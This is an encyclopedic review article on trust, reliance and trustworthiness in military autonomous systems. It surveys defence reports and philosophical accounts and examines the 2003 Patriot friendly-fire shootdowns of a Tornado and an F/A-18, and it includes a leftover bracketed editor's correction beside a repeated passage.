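# Trust and trustworthiness of autonomous systems in defence

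## Autonomy, trust and the problem they pose for armed forces

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that selects and carries out actions toward a goal with little or no human supervision. Armed forces want such systems because they can take over dangerous work, react faster than people and keep operating when communications fail. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions, such as targets, for a person to approve. In both cases somebody has to decide how far to trust the system, usually without the time or knowledge to check its workings. Someone who trusts it more than is warranted may let it kill the wrong people, while someone who trusts it too little may leave a useful system unused and send soldiers instead.

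Armed forces have adopted autonomy more slowly than their number of drones might suggest. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* that the United States had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of its military aircraft. People still operated the vast majority of the country's unmanned vehicles by remote control.

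### Autonomy as a matter of degree

The Board distinguishes automated systems, which follow fixed rules without deviation, from autonomous ones, which devise and choose between courses of action using what they know of the world, themselves and the situation. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Mayer (2023) notes in *Trusting machine intelligence* that a less stringent definition would include many weapons already in service, such as air and missile defences. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, instead treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The degree depends on the command relationship between people and machine, the kinds of decision that people delegate, and how sophisticated, mature and reliable the machine is. Analysts describe the command relationship by saying that a person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, "on the loop" if they supervise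 and can step in, and "out of the loop" if they do neither.

The US Army's Patriot missile defence system ranks high on the second variable. Once the crew has made the launchers ready, Patriot in automatic mode fires within seconds at whatever it has classified as an incoming missile (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021, *Trusted Partners*). The crew is on the loop but has very little time to intervene. However, the task is narrow and the weapon is established.

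Skyborg, a US Air Force programme, envisaged low-cost uncrewed aircraft as partners for fighter jets. They would fly ahead carrying the sensors, and the Air Force could accept losing some of the drones. People would delegate a wider range of decisions to these aircraft, even though the technology was less mature. Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that most systems based on machine learning (software that finds its own patterns in data) were not ready for operations because they performed badly in unfamiliar situations.

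Software that recommends targets looks like the mildest case. Mayer cites a team that the US military set up in 2017 to identify and track targets by applying artificial intelligence to image analysis. Such software does not move or fire anything, and the Defense Science Board calls it "autonomy at rest", as opposed to the "autonomy in motion" of robots and vehicles. A person formally makes every important decision, but how much they really decide depends on whether they check the software's recommendations or merely pass them on.

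Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue against ranking systems such as these three on a single scale of autonomy, although engineers have proposed many such scales. A mission consists of many functions that run at once and change as it proceeds, and people may delegate each of them differently. An aircraft that lands itself may still leave the choice of route to an operator, the person who works directly with the system. A machine's competence also depends on its task and setting. A household thermostat works well on its own in a house but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

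### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent (another person or a machine) will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to harm. Both conditions matter, so a soldier with nothing at stake in a machine's performance does not need to trust it.

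Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine give rise to an attitude toward it, the attitude to an intention, and the intention, if circumstances allow, to behaviour. They define trust as the attitude, and reliance, which means acting on what a system does or recommends, as the behaviour. Some researchers instead define trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the behaviour itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or operators' confidence in their own skill. Counting how often people use a machine therefore measures reliance but does not show that trust explains it.

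Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of a system together with its users and setting: whatever makes trust in it warranted. The three can come apart:

- An air-defence crew may trust its automatic mode and still engage a target by hand because there is no time to switch over. That is trust without reliance.
- A patrol under orders to follow a mine-clearing robot relies on it, whatever the patrol thinks of the robot. That is reliance without trust.
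- The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. That is trust without trustworthiness.
- Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. If the controllers were as good as their makers hoped, that was trustworthiness without trust.

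Lee and See also divide the information on which people base their trust into three kinds: performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, an operator who has only watched a drone fly well knows its performance, but has no other information to help explain odd behaviour. If the operator also knows how the drone plans its route and which missions its designers intended it for, he or she can judge whether the behaviour is a fault.

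### Too much trust and too little

If trustworthiness is what warrants trust, the aim cannot simply be to increase trust. Lee and See draw a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent undertrust, which they call distrust.

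A person whose trust in a machine is well calibrated on average can still misjudge it in a particular case. Lee and See therefore add two criteria. Trust should have resolution, meaning that a large change in capability produces a similarly large change in trust. It should also be specific, attached to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. For example, a drone may navigate well until an enemy jams its satellite signal. An operator whose trust reflects only the drone's long-run record will keep trusting it after the jamming starts.

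Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reviewed how people use automation, gave the resulting errors their usual names. Misuse is overreliance, as when people stop monitoring the machine properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Researchers working with the US Army soon adopted the terms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), an Army Research Laboratory report, starts from the finding that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

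False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the thing to be detected is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, and that a warning system catches 99 percent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 aircraft, it will flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones. About ten in eleven of its alarms are false despite its high accuracy, so a crew that learns to ignore them is responding to experience.

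Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for automating a task without regard to the effect on the people who remain. The operator is left with whatever the machine cannot do. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. Designers and managers well above the operator cause it, but the operator will probably get the blame.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Konaev and colleagues describe two kinds of error that it produces. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false automated fire alert. Automation bias arises partly because people tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort. Users can also trust a system too little. They often have high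 expectations of sophisticated software, and after a visible mistake they may trust it less than it deserves.

### What a machine can do and what it may decide

Besides the mismatch between a machine and people's opinion of it, Bradshaw and colleagues identify a second in how organisations set a machine's permissions. They point out that "autonomy" in everyday use can mean self-sufficiency, as when a person is able to live independently, or self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, as with an autonomous region of a country. For a machine, self-sufficiency is what it can do unaided and self-directedness is what people allow it to decide, and neither guarantees the other.

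When self-sufficiency and self-directedness are both low, the machine is a burden, since people must do most of the work and also watch the machine. When self-directedness exceeds self-sufficiency, the machine is free to act in situations it cannot handle, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. When self-sufficiency exceeds self-directedness, people are holding back a capable machine, and the result is under-reliance, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do a good deal by themselves. A large team of engineers still directed them closely because a failure would have been so expensive.

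Over-trust here means permitting a machine too much freedom, which is not quite the same as thinking too highly of it. A headquarters might give a drone too much freedom because its staff overrate it, or because they are short of people, even though nobody believes the drone is up to the job. The first case calls for better information, and the second for more staff or a smaller mission. A mismatch between freedom and self-sufficiency can also arise when no one has changed the permissions, because self-sufficiency depends on the situation. The same freedom may become excessive when the machine moves to a harder environment.

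Even when a machine is both highly capable and free to act, the people around it may be unable to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will stop. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore want designers to increase the machine's capability and freedom together while keeping its behaviour visible and predictable to its human partners.

Krause applies the distinction to defence and sees a trade-off. A self-sufficient machine reduces the demands on its operators and should earn their trust if it seems effective. But if it also makes combat decisions with little oversight, an error could cause a disaster that would destroy the troops' trust. Giving such a machine too little freedom, however, wastes its capabilities.

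### Whose trust is at stake

Much of the research on trust concerns a single operator at a screen. The Defense Science Board counts many more people whose trust matters, from commanders and testers to lawmakers and the American public. These groups face different risks and see different evidence.

The operator sees the machine at work and may be close enough to be hurt when it fails. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a supply convoy in which soldiers drive the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, estimated that such convoys would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. A soldier in the convoy needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle.

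The commander, who orders the system's use and answers for the result, may never see it operate. Planning an air campaign often takes several days, and the Board expected software to propose changes to the plan far faster than that. A commander who accepts the changes needs some explanation of them. The approving authority, the official or body that decides whether a system may be fielded and for what use, is even further from its operation and relies mainly on test results. A system that keeps learning after approval may come to differ from the one that was approved.

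Political leaders must justify the system to voters and allies, some of whom insist on "meaningful human control", a contested standard that people must keep real influence over the use of force. Allies' trust also matters in practice, because coalition forces will struggle to fight together if commanders from one country trust a system and those from another do not. Krause finds public opposition to lethal autonomous weapons, with 56 percent of Britons against them in one poll, but also finds that this opposition weakens when the questions give a military context.

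Trust at one level does not carry over to the next. Soldiers may refuse to use a system that an authority has approved, or take to one that their government would never defend in public. Krause adds that trust in a system depends partly on trust in whoever made and issued it, and that this second kind of trust becomes harder to secure as armed forces buy from commercial firms with no history of defence work.

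### How trust came to be called the central problem

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) already listed operators' "lack of trust" among the barriers to using unmanned systems. It also reported that the Pentagon had rushed these systems into the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan without adequate training or support, and that proven functions such as automatic landing were underused.

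The Pentagon had rushed machines to war zones without adequate training or support, and proven functions such as automatic landing were underused. Trust was one of several obstacles.

[Correction for the editor: delete the last three sentences of the paragraph before this one, from "It had other complaints" on, and replace them with "It had other complaints as well." followed by the two sentences above. The 2012 report's opening memos do not name Iraq or Afghanistan.]

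Four years later, trust had become the main concern in the Defense Science Board's 2016 study, which the Pentagon commissioned to find out what was preventing wider use of autonomy. The study called trust "core" to success, and the subject shaped many of its recommendations. The Board argued that commercial machines mostly do safe, repetitive work in settings their owners control, whereas military machines face an enemy who is trying to deceive or destroy them, and their mistakes can kill friendly troops or civilians.

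The Board then set out what undermines trust between people and machines. A machine may sense and reason differently from a person, and may not detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. The people working with it may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do or redirect it. They and the machine may also pursue different goals. In several airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was commanding a climb. Poor interfaces make these problems worse, and a machine that learns can change after testing so that its earlier results no longer apply.

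The Board answered that designers should build the system to be trustworthy for its intended missions and give people a way to tell, during use, whether it is still working within its competence. Testing would continue throughout the system's life, and "red teams", independent groups that think like an adversary, would look for weaknesses at every stage. The Board held that people would misapply systems they trusted too much or too little, and that without trust the armed forces would adopt autonomous systems only for missions they could perform in no other way.

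Krause's review brought the argument to Britain. It appeared under the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a group from the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London that coordinates a £33 million research programme. Krause writes for multidisciplinary teams that design trustworthy systems for UK defence, and for people concerned with the resulting policy. The review, which Krause calls exploratory, surveys published material, mostly official and think-tank reports.

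Krause mainly argues that trust in these systems is as much a social matter as a technical one, and that trust within the armed forces is underdeveloped and too little studied. Soldiers will probably prefer a slower weapon that always works to a novel one that might not, and they build trust gradually but lose it quickly. Krause therefore recommends long-term engagement, training in which troops learn to "trust but verify", and rigorous testing by people in addition to any software that certifies the systems. Konaev and colleagues found a similar imbalance in American research, where few military programmes studied trust directly and most tried to build it into the machine through features such as explanations and reliability. They consider that engineering necessary, but insufficient without research on the people who will use the systems.

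## What makes a military machine trustworthy: the conceptual arguments

The view that engineering alone will not produce trust does not explain what would make a military machine trustworthy. The proposed answers differ considerably and are easiest to compare by applying them to a single case.

Suppose a drone searches for enemy armoured vehicles and marks them on a screen for its crew to attack. In trials, 97 of every 100 objects it marked were armoured vehicles. In some conditions where the light, ground or civilian traffic differs from the trials in ways that affect the software, only 60 of every 100 are. A person would often not notice the difference in conditions, and the marks look the same everywhere, so the crew cannot tell when the drone is less accurate.

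### Tate's three conditions

A definition that suits this case comes from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. Tate wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, and calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its task well.
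2. When people use it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly.

Testers can check whether a machine performs well and avoids harmful behaviour by having experts use it as its designers intended. Whether ordinary crews use it correctly depends as much on their training, their workload and what the machine shows them as on how it works, so the same machine can meet this condition with one crew and fail it with another. On Tate's account, trustworthiness therefore belongs to the human-machine team, and nobody can establish it by examining the machine alone. A human-machine team consists of people and machines that share a task and depend on each other's actions.

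Tate gives two civilian examples. A self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in. Software for reading medical images helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients fared worse overall. Researchers attribute this to people behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment, which is also a reason to be careful with the results of military trials.

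Whether the drone meets the requirements for performance and harmful behaviour depends on what counts as correct use. If the manual restricts it to situations like those of the trials, any mistake it makes elsewhere counts as the result of misuse, and the drone meets both requirements. A manufacturer could excuse almost any machine this way. Tate's condition about users prevents this, because crews can keep to the limits only if they can recognise them.

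Suppose that a fifth of the drone's marks fall outside the tested conditions. Out of 1,000 marks, the 800 in familiar conditions include 24 mistakes and the 200 in unfamiliar conditions include 80. A crew that could recognise the unfamiliar conditions could check those 200 marks by other means, or hold fire, and so avoid most of the mistakes without changing the drone.

### Why Tate denies that trust can be "built in"

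Tate rejects the idea that trust can be built into a machine, which is how engineers and executives often speak of it, and quotes Konaev and colleagues' summary of such research as an example. Tate objects partly because operators, commanders and politicians need different things from a system. An operator, for instance, needs to rely on it at the right moments, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as on test results.

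A manufacturer can make a garment durable or a watch accurate without the buyer's help, but Tate knows of no comparable way to produce the right attitude in a crew, and expects designers to need a good deal of trial and error with users. Transparency does not solve the problem either, because the explanation that helps an operator decide when to rely on a machine will generally not satisfy a regulator.

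Some things that raise trust in a machine have nothing to do with the machine itself. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This was irrelevant to regulators, but it may well have reassured passengers.

Tate accepts that hardware and software shape how people work with a machine, and holds that later changes to training or screens cannot in general repair a bad design. So designers cannot guarantee that a crew will trust a machine appropriately, but they can make appropriate trust nearly impossible, as the drone's designers did by making every mark look the same.

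Somebody in authority must also know when the system is trustworthy. Tate compares machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. As a remedy, Tate proposes the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use.

### Predicting a machine and knowing its reasons

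Tate's definition requires a system to behave "dependably". Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, doubt that any truly autonomous weapon could be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. They distinguish trust based only on predicting what someone or something will do from trust based on understanding a partner's values, beliefs and dispositions.

The slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in each other because training cannot cover every situation in battle. A soldier who knows what a comrade cares about can guess what the comrade will do in a situation new to both of them.

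An autonomous weapon fits neither case. It may behave in new ways even in familiar surroundings, so its past behaviour is a poor guide. It also has no human beliefs or desires, and the terms in which soldiers explain each other's actions may not apply to it, especially if it learns. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. In their article they add that current ways of buying weapons and training troops give soldiers no way to develop the deeper kind of trust. The slides suggest three changes: a specialist soldier who acts as the weapon's "handler", training alongside the full unit in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and a new way of developing and buying weapons so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses.

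This argument concerns weapons that select and attack targets without an operator, respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal. The drone is much closer to ordinary equipment, since its crew decides whether to attack. It still fails in untested conditions, which thin trust does not cover. Knowing something about why it marks an object would help. For example, a crew that knew it identified objects by their tracks and low outline would be wary of it around bulldozers.

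Understanding how a machine works is different from knowing its values. *Principles into Practice*, a set of teaching cards on military ethics, seems to conflate the two when it recommends transparency as a way to develop interpersonal trust in autonomous weapons. A soldier who can follow a machine's calculations can predict it better, but this does not show that the machine cares about the outcome.

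*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 publications on autonomous weapons, also presents a choice between tool and comrade. It describes trust as a "binary decision". Reliability and predictability are enough if one regards the weapon as a tool, but a moral agent has to meet a higher standard. More than half of the publications listed in the review are position papers and only a few are surveys, so this literature offers little evidence on whether soldiers think in these terms.

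### Competence, integrity and the trust of civilians

Management research divides the grounds for trust into competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). Between people, one breach of integrity may destroy trust where one lapse of competence would not. People also generalise more freely from integrity than from competence. Someone who keeps a promise about money seems likely to keep other promises, but a good pilot may not be a good mechanic.

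A drone has no motives, so any integrity has to lie with the organisations behind it. Judging their integrity separately from the drone's competence reveals a fault that a performance test would miss. If the manufacturer advertises 97 percent accuracy without giving a source for the figure, the drone is no less competent, but the crew has less reason to believe the other claims in the brochure.

Beyond a certain point, greater competence might even reduce trust. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert players but turned out to be very strong. Soldiers might reasonably hesitate over an equally baffling order from a machine, even if the machine were the better judge. Experiments would have to test whether greater competence does reduce trust in this way.

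Integrity matters to civilians too, and philosophers have disagreed about whether a force made up mostly of robots could win their support in a counter-insurgency. Those who doubt it argue that civilians want soldiers whose good character leads them to take civilians into account, and robots lack character. If a robot ever acquired it, the robot would matter morally as much as a soldier does, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone. A government that risks no soldiers may also seem ready to withdraw at any moment.

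The reply is that civilians seldom have good evidence of a foreign soldier's character, because orders and the threat of punishment hide the soldier's motives. They may instead judge the force by whether it follows its rules, which robots could do. The absence of soldiers might suggest weak commitment in some conflicts but not others. Both sides make psychological claims about civilians, and the reply seems more plausible where the foreign troops and the population share few values.

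### Four sources of trust in British doctrine

The UK Ministry of Defence's concept note *Human-machine teaming* (2018) lists four factors that affect users' trust in a system: mechanical understanding, predictability, familiarity and context. Much of its wording is about feelings. People tend to be more comfortable with a system they understand, and more likely to have confidence in one they often see working. The four factors are not equally good guides to whether this comfort and confidence are warranted.

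Predictability comes closest to trustworthiness. A crew that can consistently anticipate what the drone will do can avoid using it where it performs badly. The note also counts a system's tolerance of faults and erroneous data as part of predictability, and testers can measure this tolerance. Predictability is not enough, however, because a machine can make errors that are predictable.

Trustworthiness also depends on context. The note gives the example of people driving more cautiously on an icy road. Drivers can often see the ice and know what it does to a car, but the drone's crew has no comparable cue.

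Familiarity is more likely to mislead. Fifty successful flights over the trial ground will probably make a crew more confident in the drone everywhere, although they are evidence only about similar places. Understanding how the drone works can raise or lower confidence. Someone who learns how this drone's software recognises vehicles may feel more comfortable with it, but ought to feel less so.

*Human-machine teaming* adds that trust matters more as each operator takes on more machines. If the machines become less reliable, trust in the whole system falls quickly, and operators who lack trust have to work harder. In British trials in 2016, operators could handle four or five systems at once if none required concentrated attention. An operator watching five drones therefore can't easily examine each mark carefully. The note also warns that software may filter information until just one rational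 choice remains, so that the person only appears to decide.

### Handlers instead of users

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) takes a more favourable view of familiarity and develops the idea of a handler at length. It begins with research by Malle and Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Reliability and capability make up "performance trust", and sincerity and ethics make up "moral trust". A system can do better on one kind of trust and worse on the other. For example, a drone that holds back when civilians are near will be less reliable at striking targets, and may be more ethical for that reason. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy while a regular unit at war with a similar army trusts it.

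Wood then argues that trust does not require transparency. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, and pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would. Instead of transparency, a dog's handler has long acquaintance with the dog and a feel for when it is liable to misbehave. Explanations from a machine can even reduce trust, because a user who catches a wrong or misleading one may trust the machine less than if it had offered none.

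Handlers would acquire this feel by working with the machine from its training onward. They would learn what data the system trains on and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether to use it, and refuse if the risk to civilians was too great. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. Wood holds handlers responsible for what the machine does, as a dog handler is responsible for the decision to take off the muzzle.

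Wood concedes that machines differ from dogs. An error can spread across a network of machines. The warning signs also differ, because dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while a machine may fail because of jamming or because an enemy has corrupted its training data. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move between robot bodies, so that they can accept losing one.

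This proposal would help the drone's crew, because people who had spent weeks trying to fool the drone would probably have found some of the conditions in which it fails. But a dog gives its handler many signals, for instance through its posture and ears, and its temperament does not change overnight. The drone gives the same mark whether it is right or wrong, and a software update could make the intuition a handler has built up about it useless. Wood notes in a footnote that trust from familiarity may not translate directly into predictability, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. The proposal is a sketch, and it is unknown whether handlers' "gut feelings" about software would be reliable.

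### From reliability to fit

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, wants to change what people require of military machines. He accepts that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it if it is faulty. The standard works less well for software that drafts plans or predicts what an enemy intends. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows Kay and King's distinction between "puzzles", which have a right answer and can be answered better with more data, and "mysteries", which have no right answer and will not be resolved by more data.

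Pfaff cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that a machine may be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a machine that hardly ever fails but stay alert when using a less reliable one.

Pfaff therefore proposes to judge the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures by its "cognitive fit" with the environment. This fit has three parts. Representational fit depends on whether the system detects the relevant facts and presents them accurately and intelligibly, without overloading people. Inferential fit depends on whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context. Adaptive fit depends on whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether the system revises its picture of events in response to feedback. Commanders and staff would assess all three in every decision cycle and look for signs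 that this picture was becoming less accurate.

By Pfaff's distinction, the drone's task is a puzzle, since an object either is an armoured vehicle or is not. Yet the idea of fit describes the drone's defect better than reliability does. The drone detects vehicles well enough in familiar conditions but gives no indication of how far to believe it today, which is what the crew most needs to know. Being able to check a mark "in principle" is also little help to a crew with a few seconds to decide.

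Fit has no agreed measure. Pfaff gives no threshold at which fit becomes good enough, and the commentary reports no trial of the method. The commentary's comparison with predators, which can miss some prey and still catch enough to survive, suits planning better than targeting, where a crew that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill a family. For targeting, an approving authority will still want to know the error rate.

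### Whether anyone can trust a machine

All of these accounts assume that trust in a machine makes sense. Ryan (2020) rejects this assumption in *In AI We Trust*. On Ryan's analysis, a person who trusts somebody to do something is confident that they will do it, believes them competent and is vulnerable to what they do. The person also thinks that they act out of goodwill or because they ought to, and may feel betrayed if they fail. Artificial intelligence can meet the first three conditions but not the others, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. Some theorists drop the requirement about motives and treat trust as a rational prediction, but Ryan calls this mere reliance.

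Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Lee and See's definition doesn't require the machine to have motives, so by their definition a crew can trust a drone. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly says that people trust AI when they hold certain expectations of its behaviour, without crediting it with intentions or morality. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds a related view, that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as something like social partners. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced and may deceive people about what the machine can do. That risk is real, and Wood comes close to it in recommending that handlers view machines as collaborators whether or not the machines are agents.

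Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, add that morally trustworthy AI is unnecessary even as an aim. They draw on experiments suggesting that people calibrate their reliance better when they receive a score for the machine's reliability, such as the F1 score. For the drone this would be

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false marks + misses)

where hits are armoured vehicles that it marks, false marks are other objects that it marks, and misses are armoured vehicles that it overlooks. If the trials contained 100 armoured vehicles, and the drone marked 97 of them and 3 other objects, its score would be 194 ÷ 200, or 0.97.

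A score like this measures how competent the drone was in the trials. It helps the crew on a given day only if someone has measured it in the same conditions, so Dorsch and Deroy's proposal would not help this crew unless the drone could also detect that conditions had changed. The formula also counts missing a tank and marking a bus as a tank as equally bad errors, which few commanders or civilians would accept.

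Somebody makes a moral choice during design about how to weigh those two errors, which gives some support to those who defend the word "trustworthy". *Keep Trusting* proposes keeping the term "trustworthy AI" because it captures the ethically relevant and value-laden aspects of how people design and use such systems. Other philosophers derive what an artefact ought to do from its function, without supposing that it has motives, as when we say a knife ought to cut. On this view, a drone that marks buses fails to do what it ought to do, even though it betrays nobody.

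Ryan also objects that calling a machine trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it, and this objection applies under any definition. Armed forces have reasons to favour the language of trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) describes how they need personnel to be willing to use the machines, the public to trust defence, and allies to have confidence in each other's developments. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, finds that states negotiating over regulation concentrate instead on human control and almost never discuss relying on trust in the system. Tate, who does not object to the machines themselves, also prefers to talk about "assured trustworthiness" and "appropriate reliance".

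The handler model names a person who answers for the machine, which seems to meet Ryan's objection. But if the crew attacks a bus that the drone has marked, they could not have known that this mark was worse than the previous fifty. Blaming them would be the outcome Parasuraman and Riley predicted for operators. Saying that the crew "trusted the drone too much" is true by Lee and See's definition, but it has much the same effect as blaming them, because it leaves out the manufacturer who never established the drone's limits and the official who approved it without asking what they were.

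## Accident investigations: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Official inquiries into friendly fire have to decide how much blame belongs to the people who fired and how much to those who designed, bought and approved the weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy fighters and hit one, whose crew survived. Automation played a large part in the Patriot cases and a smaller, less direct part in the *Gettysburg* case.

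### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003 two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The RAF's Board of Inquiry worked out what happened next, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings:

1. The second Tornado began its descent. Its flight profile now met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.
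2. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. No reply came.
4. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training concentrated on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's weapons or how to spot false alarms.

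The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement, but it had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had procedures for flying without IFF but could not have known they needed them.

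Five of the eight contributory factors the RAF Board listed concern Patriot and its crew. US Central Command also investigated. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, and the RAF Board also held that the crew had followed the rules, but each account gives most prominence to the other country's equipment. The British account is more persuasive because it also criticises the British side for the IFF fault and for misleading instructions to aircrew.

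### The F/A-18

The Army reacted to the loss of the Tornado by trusting Patriot less. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units began to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a "second look".

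On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director had either forgotten or never known, so the first available launcher fired. A Patriot interceptor turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked on to an F/A-18. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*.

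The Tornado's crew died because people accepted a wrong classification, whereas White died although nobody had decided to fire. The standby rule, a precaution against trusting the machine too much, helped to cause the second accident by turning a routine order to get ready into an order to shoot. More scepticism about the track might have helped, but the director most needed to know which mode the batteries were in.

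An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The signs of a false track are easy to pick out once you know it was false, but the director had only moments to notice them and had worked for years in an organisation that treated Patriot as reliable. Hawley's accounts differ on what the radar was tracking. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the radar had never been tracking the aircraft. If that is right, better software for telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved White.

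### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft and misidentification is much more likely. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley and others concluded that its automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the mode.

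In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home proud of Patriot and comfortable with the automatic mode. It then gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them.

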